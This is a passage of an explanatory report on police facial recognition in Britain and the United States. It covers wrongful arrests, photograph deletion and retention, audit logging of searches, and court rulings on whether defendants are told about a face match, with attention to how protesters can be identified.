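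The police chiefs' documents recorded no wrongful arrests from national database searches up to November 2025. The APCC, which represents England and Wales's elected police and crime commissioners, said this was "more by luck than design". Forces may also fail to notice or report such arrests. Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* describes how police arrested a man named Choudhury over a burglary 100 miles away after a face match. He offered evidence that he had been at work meetings in Southampton that day, but they took him into custody. He has complained to Thames Valley Police.

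Reporters have found more cases of the same mistake by American police. In January 2025 MacMillan and two Washington Post colleagues published a second investigation, *Arrested by AI*, which examined 23 police departments with detailed records of their facial recognition use. Fifteen of them, in 12 states, had arrested people the software picked out, with no independent evidence linking them to the crime. Most of these arrests broke the departments' own rules. The reporters also counted at least eight wrongful arrests nationwide and concluded that police could probably have avoided most of them by checking basic evidence such as alibis, tattoos or fingerprints.

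Those departments had the right rule on paper, but a judge can enforce the similar rule in Detroit's settlement, which may explain why police there now run so few searches.

### Deleting a face, a video and a photograph

When police say they delete people's data, they usually mean templates, such as those of passers-by who match nobody on a live watchlist. Deleting them prevents a force from building up a store of everybody's templates, like the one Hamburg's police created after the G20 summit.

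Police may still have video of a marcher, though, after the live system deletes the marcher's template. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* points out that police routinely film demonstrations and may search the footage afterwards.

To identify a protester later, police need a picture from the march and a picture with a name attached. Deleting only one kind of data often leaves them another way to identify the person.

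| What police delete | How they could still identify a marcher |
|---|---|
| Her template from the live scan | Compute a new one from the video |
| The template and the police video | Use phone video, CCTV or pictures on social media |
| Her custody photograph | Search another collection, such as passport pictures or Clearview AI's |

Custody photographs matter most to people who protest often, because police sometimes arrest marchers and release them without charge. In 2012 the High Court ruled that the Metropolitan Police were acting unlawfully by keeping photographs of unconvicted people on much the same terms as those of convicted people. More than a decade later, the national database and local ones still held hundreds of thousands of pictures of people who had never been charged or had been cleared, according to Liberty Investigates' *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police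 databases*. The inspectors found in 2026 that forces were still keeping images they should have deleted.

Choudhury's arrest shows what can happen when police keep photographs of people they release. Police had his picture only because they had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out. They released him without further action but kept the photograph, and the software later matched it to a burglar. Police have now taken a second picture of him, and he fears it will lead to more arrests.

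Old photographs can also end up on live watchlists. Computer Weekly reports that senior officers from the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police told a House of Lords committee in December 2023 that their forces chose pictures by the crime category attached to each photograph, without assessing the threat each person posed at the time. The Met has since tightened its policy, but a photograph that should have been deleted could still carry a category that qualifies it for the list.

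Deletion can also hurt protesters by destroying evidence they need. The Indian Supreme Court ordered police to preserve their footage of the student protests because it might prove police violence, and the cameras in Cardiff deleted the only evidence that they had scanned Ed Bridges. A court or another outside body could keep the recordings available for complaints and require officers to get permission to search them. None of the forces described here does this.

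### What a log has to record

An audit log is useful if someone not involved in the investigation can reconstruct each search from it. That requires the officer's name, the time, the picture and its source, the database, the threshold and the suspected offence. The log should also list the candidates the software returned, who reviewed them and what police did next. To find misuse against protesters, an auditor would also need to know which pictures came from demonstrations.

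British records fall well short of this. According to Local Government Lawyer, the Information Commissioner's Office audited five forces and asked for clear records of what personal information police use, where they get it and whom they share it with. Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch says police are not logging their retrospective searches, so people may become suspects without ever learning why.

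In 2023–24 the Metropolitan Police ran 31,078 face searches on the national database and Police Scotland ran 3,813, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* (2025). London has less than twice Scotland's population, so the Met searched about five times as often per head. The totals alone can't explain the difference. London may have more crime with usable footage, or its officers may run searches more readily. A log that gave the offence for each search would show which explanation is right.

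Logs have exposed missing checks and personal misuse. In New York, police ran about 26,000 searches and skipped a supervisor's check on roughly 8,700 of them, according to CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026). CaraComp sells face-comparison software, and its article is weaker evidence than the police records would be. If the figure is right, police skipped a required check in a third of searches, and these omissions could be counted only because the records had a place for the supervisor's approval.

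In Evansville, Indiana, an officer resigned in 2025 after police reviewed their use of Clearview AI before renewing the contract. Police noticed him in the search log because he had run far more searches than his work could explain. The police chief said the officer had used the software for personal reasons and had entered a genuine case number to hide it.

Someone who searches once is much harder to catch. If an auditor checks a random share *s* of all searches, and an officer has made *n* improper ones, the chance that the auditor looks at one or more of them is

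1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*.

If auditors check 5% of searches at random, they have about a 92% chance of examining at least one of an officer's 50 improper searches. If the officer made only one, to look up an organiser, the chance is 5%, and the auditor must still recognise that the stated reason was false. Auditors could improve those odds by checking every search that used a picture from a demonstration.

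It also helps if another body holds a record that police cannot edit. The judge in Buenos Aires examined the city's dealings with the national identity registry to establish how much biometric data the city had obtained.

A log of every face police searched after a march is also a record of who may have been there, so officers should not be able to browse it. The log is safer with an outside auditor than with the unit that ran the searches.

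### A defendant who is never told

Police usually use a face match to start an investigation, then gather the evidence used in court. If nobody tells a defendant about the match, he knows only that a witness picked him from a line-up. He cannot ask how blurred the picture was, which other candidates the software returned, or whether the match tainted the line-up, as happened in Detroit.

Two American appeals courts have treated such requests very differently. In Florida, police looking for a man who had sold them cocaine ran a phone picture through facial recognition software, which returned several candidates. One was Willie Lynch, who said they had the wrong man. He asked for the other candidates' photographs but never received them, so he could not show that those people resembled the seller. In *Lynch v. State* (2018), the appeals court upheld his conviction because he had not shown this.

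In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), by contrast, a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give Francisco Arteaga's lawyers information about the facial recognition software and the search that had led police to him, including the software's error rates. Police investigating a shop robbery had asked New York's police to search for the robber's face, and after the search led them to Arteaga, witnesses chose his photograph. The judges ruled that he needed the information to test whether the identification was reliable.

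The New Jersey approach is better, since it doesn't require defendants to prove what is in documents that only the police have. It also gives police a reason to do the search properly, because they know a defense lawyer may examine it. The case against Zuhdi Ahmed, the student accused over the Columbia protest, collapsed after his lawyers learned which agency had searched for him.

However, disclosure generally begins only when prosecutors bring a charge. A marcher whom police identify and add to a file but never prosecute has no trial at which to seek it, and neither does someone who only gets a warning visit at home. To cover these people, police would have to either notify everyone they identified, once this could no longer harm an investigation, or answer truthfully when people asked whether they had been identified.

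### When the search is deliberate

Suppose an officer wants the name of a woman who is leading a peaceful march, and has a sharp picture of her from social media. The match will pass the threshold, and a colleague who checks it will confirm it. If he never arrests her, she will not find out about the search.

If police may search only custody photographs and have deleted those of people they never charged, they cannot use facial recognition to identify a protester with no criminal record. New York's rule protected Ahmed in this way until a fire marshal searched Clearview AI, so the restriction must also cover searches by other agencies.

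Requiring officers to log an offence for each search would also make it harder to search without one, because the officer would have to invent it. An officer can lose his job over a false entry, as one did in Evansville. According to its equality impact assessment, the Metropolitan Police already allows retrospective searches only for the purposes listed in its policy, so an auditor can check each log entry against that list.

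That deters an officer acting alone. If his commanders want the woman's name, they can approve the search, give a reason for it and audit it themselves. Then only an outside body with the power to refuse the search, or to read the log and order the result deleted, could protect her.
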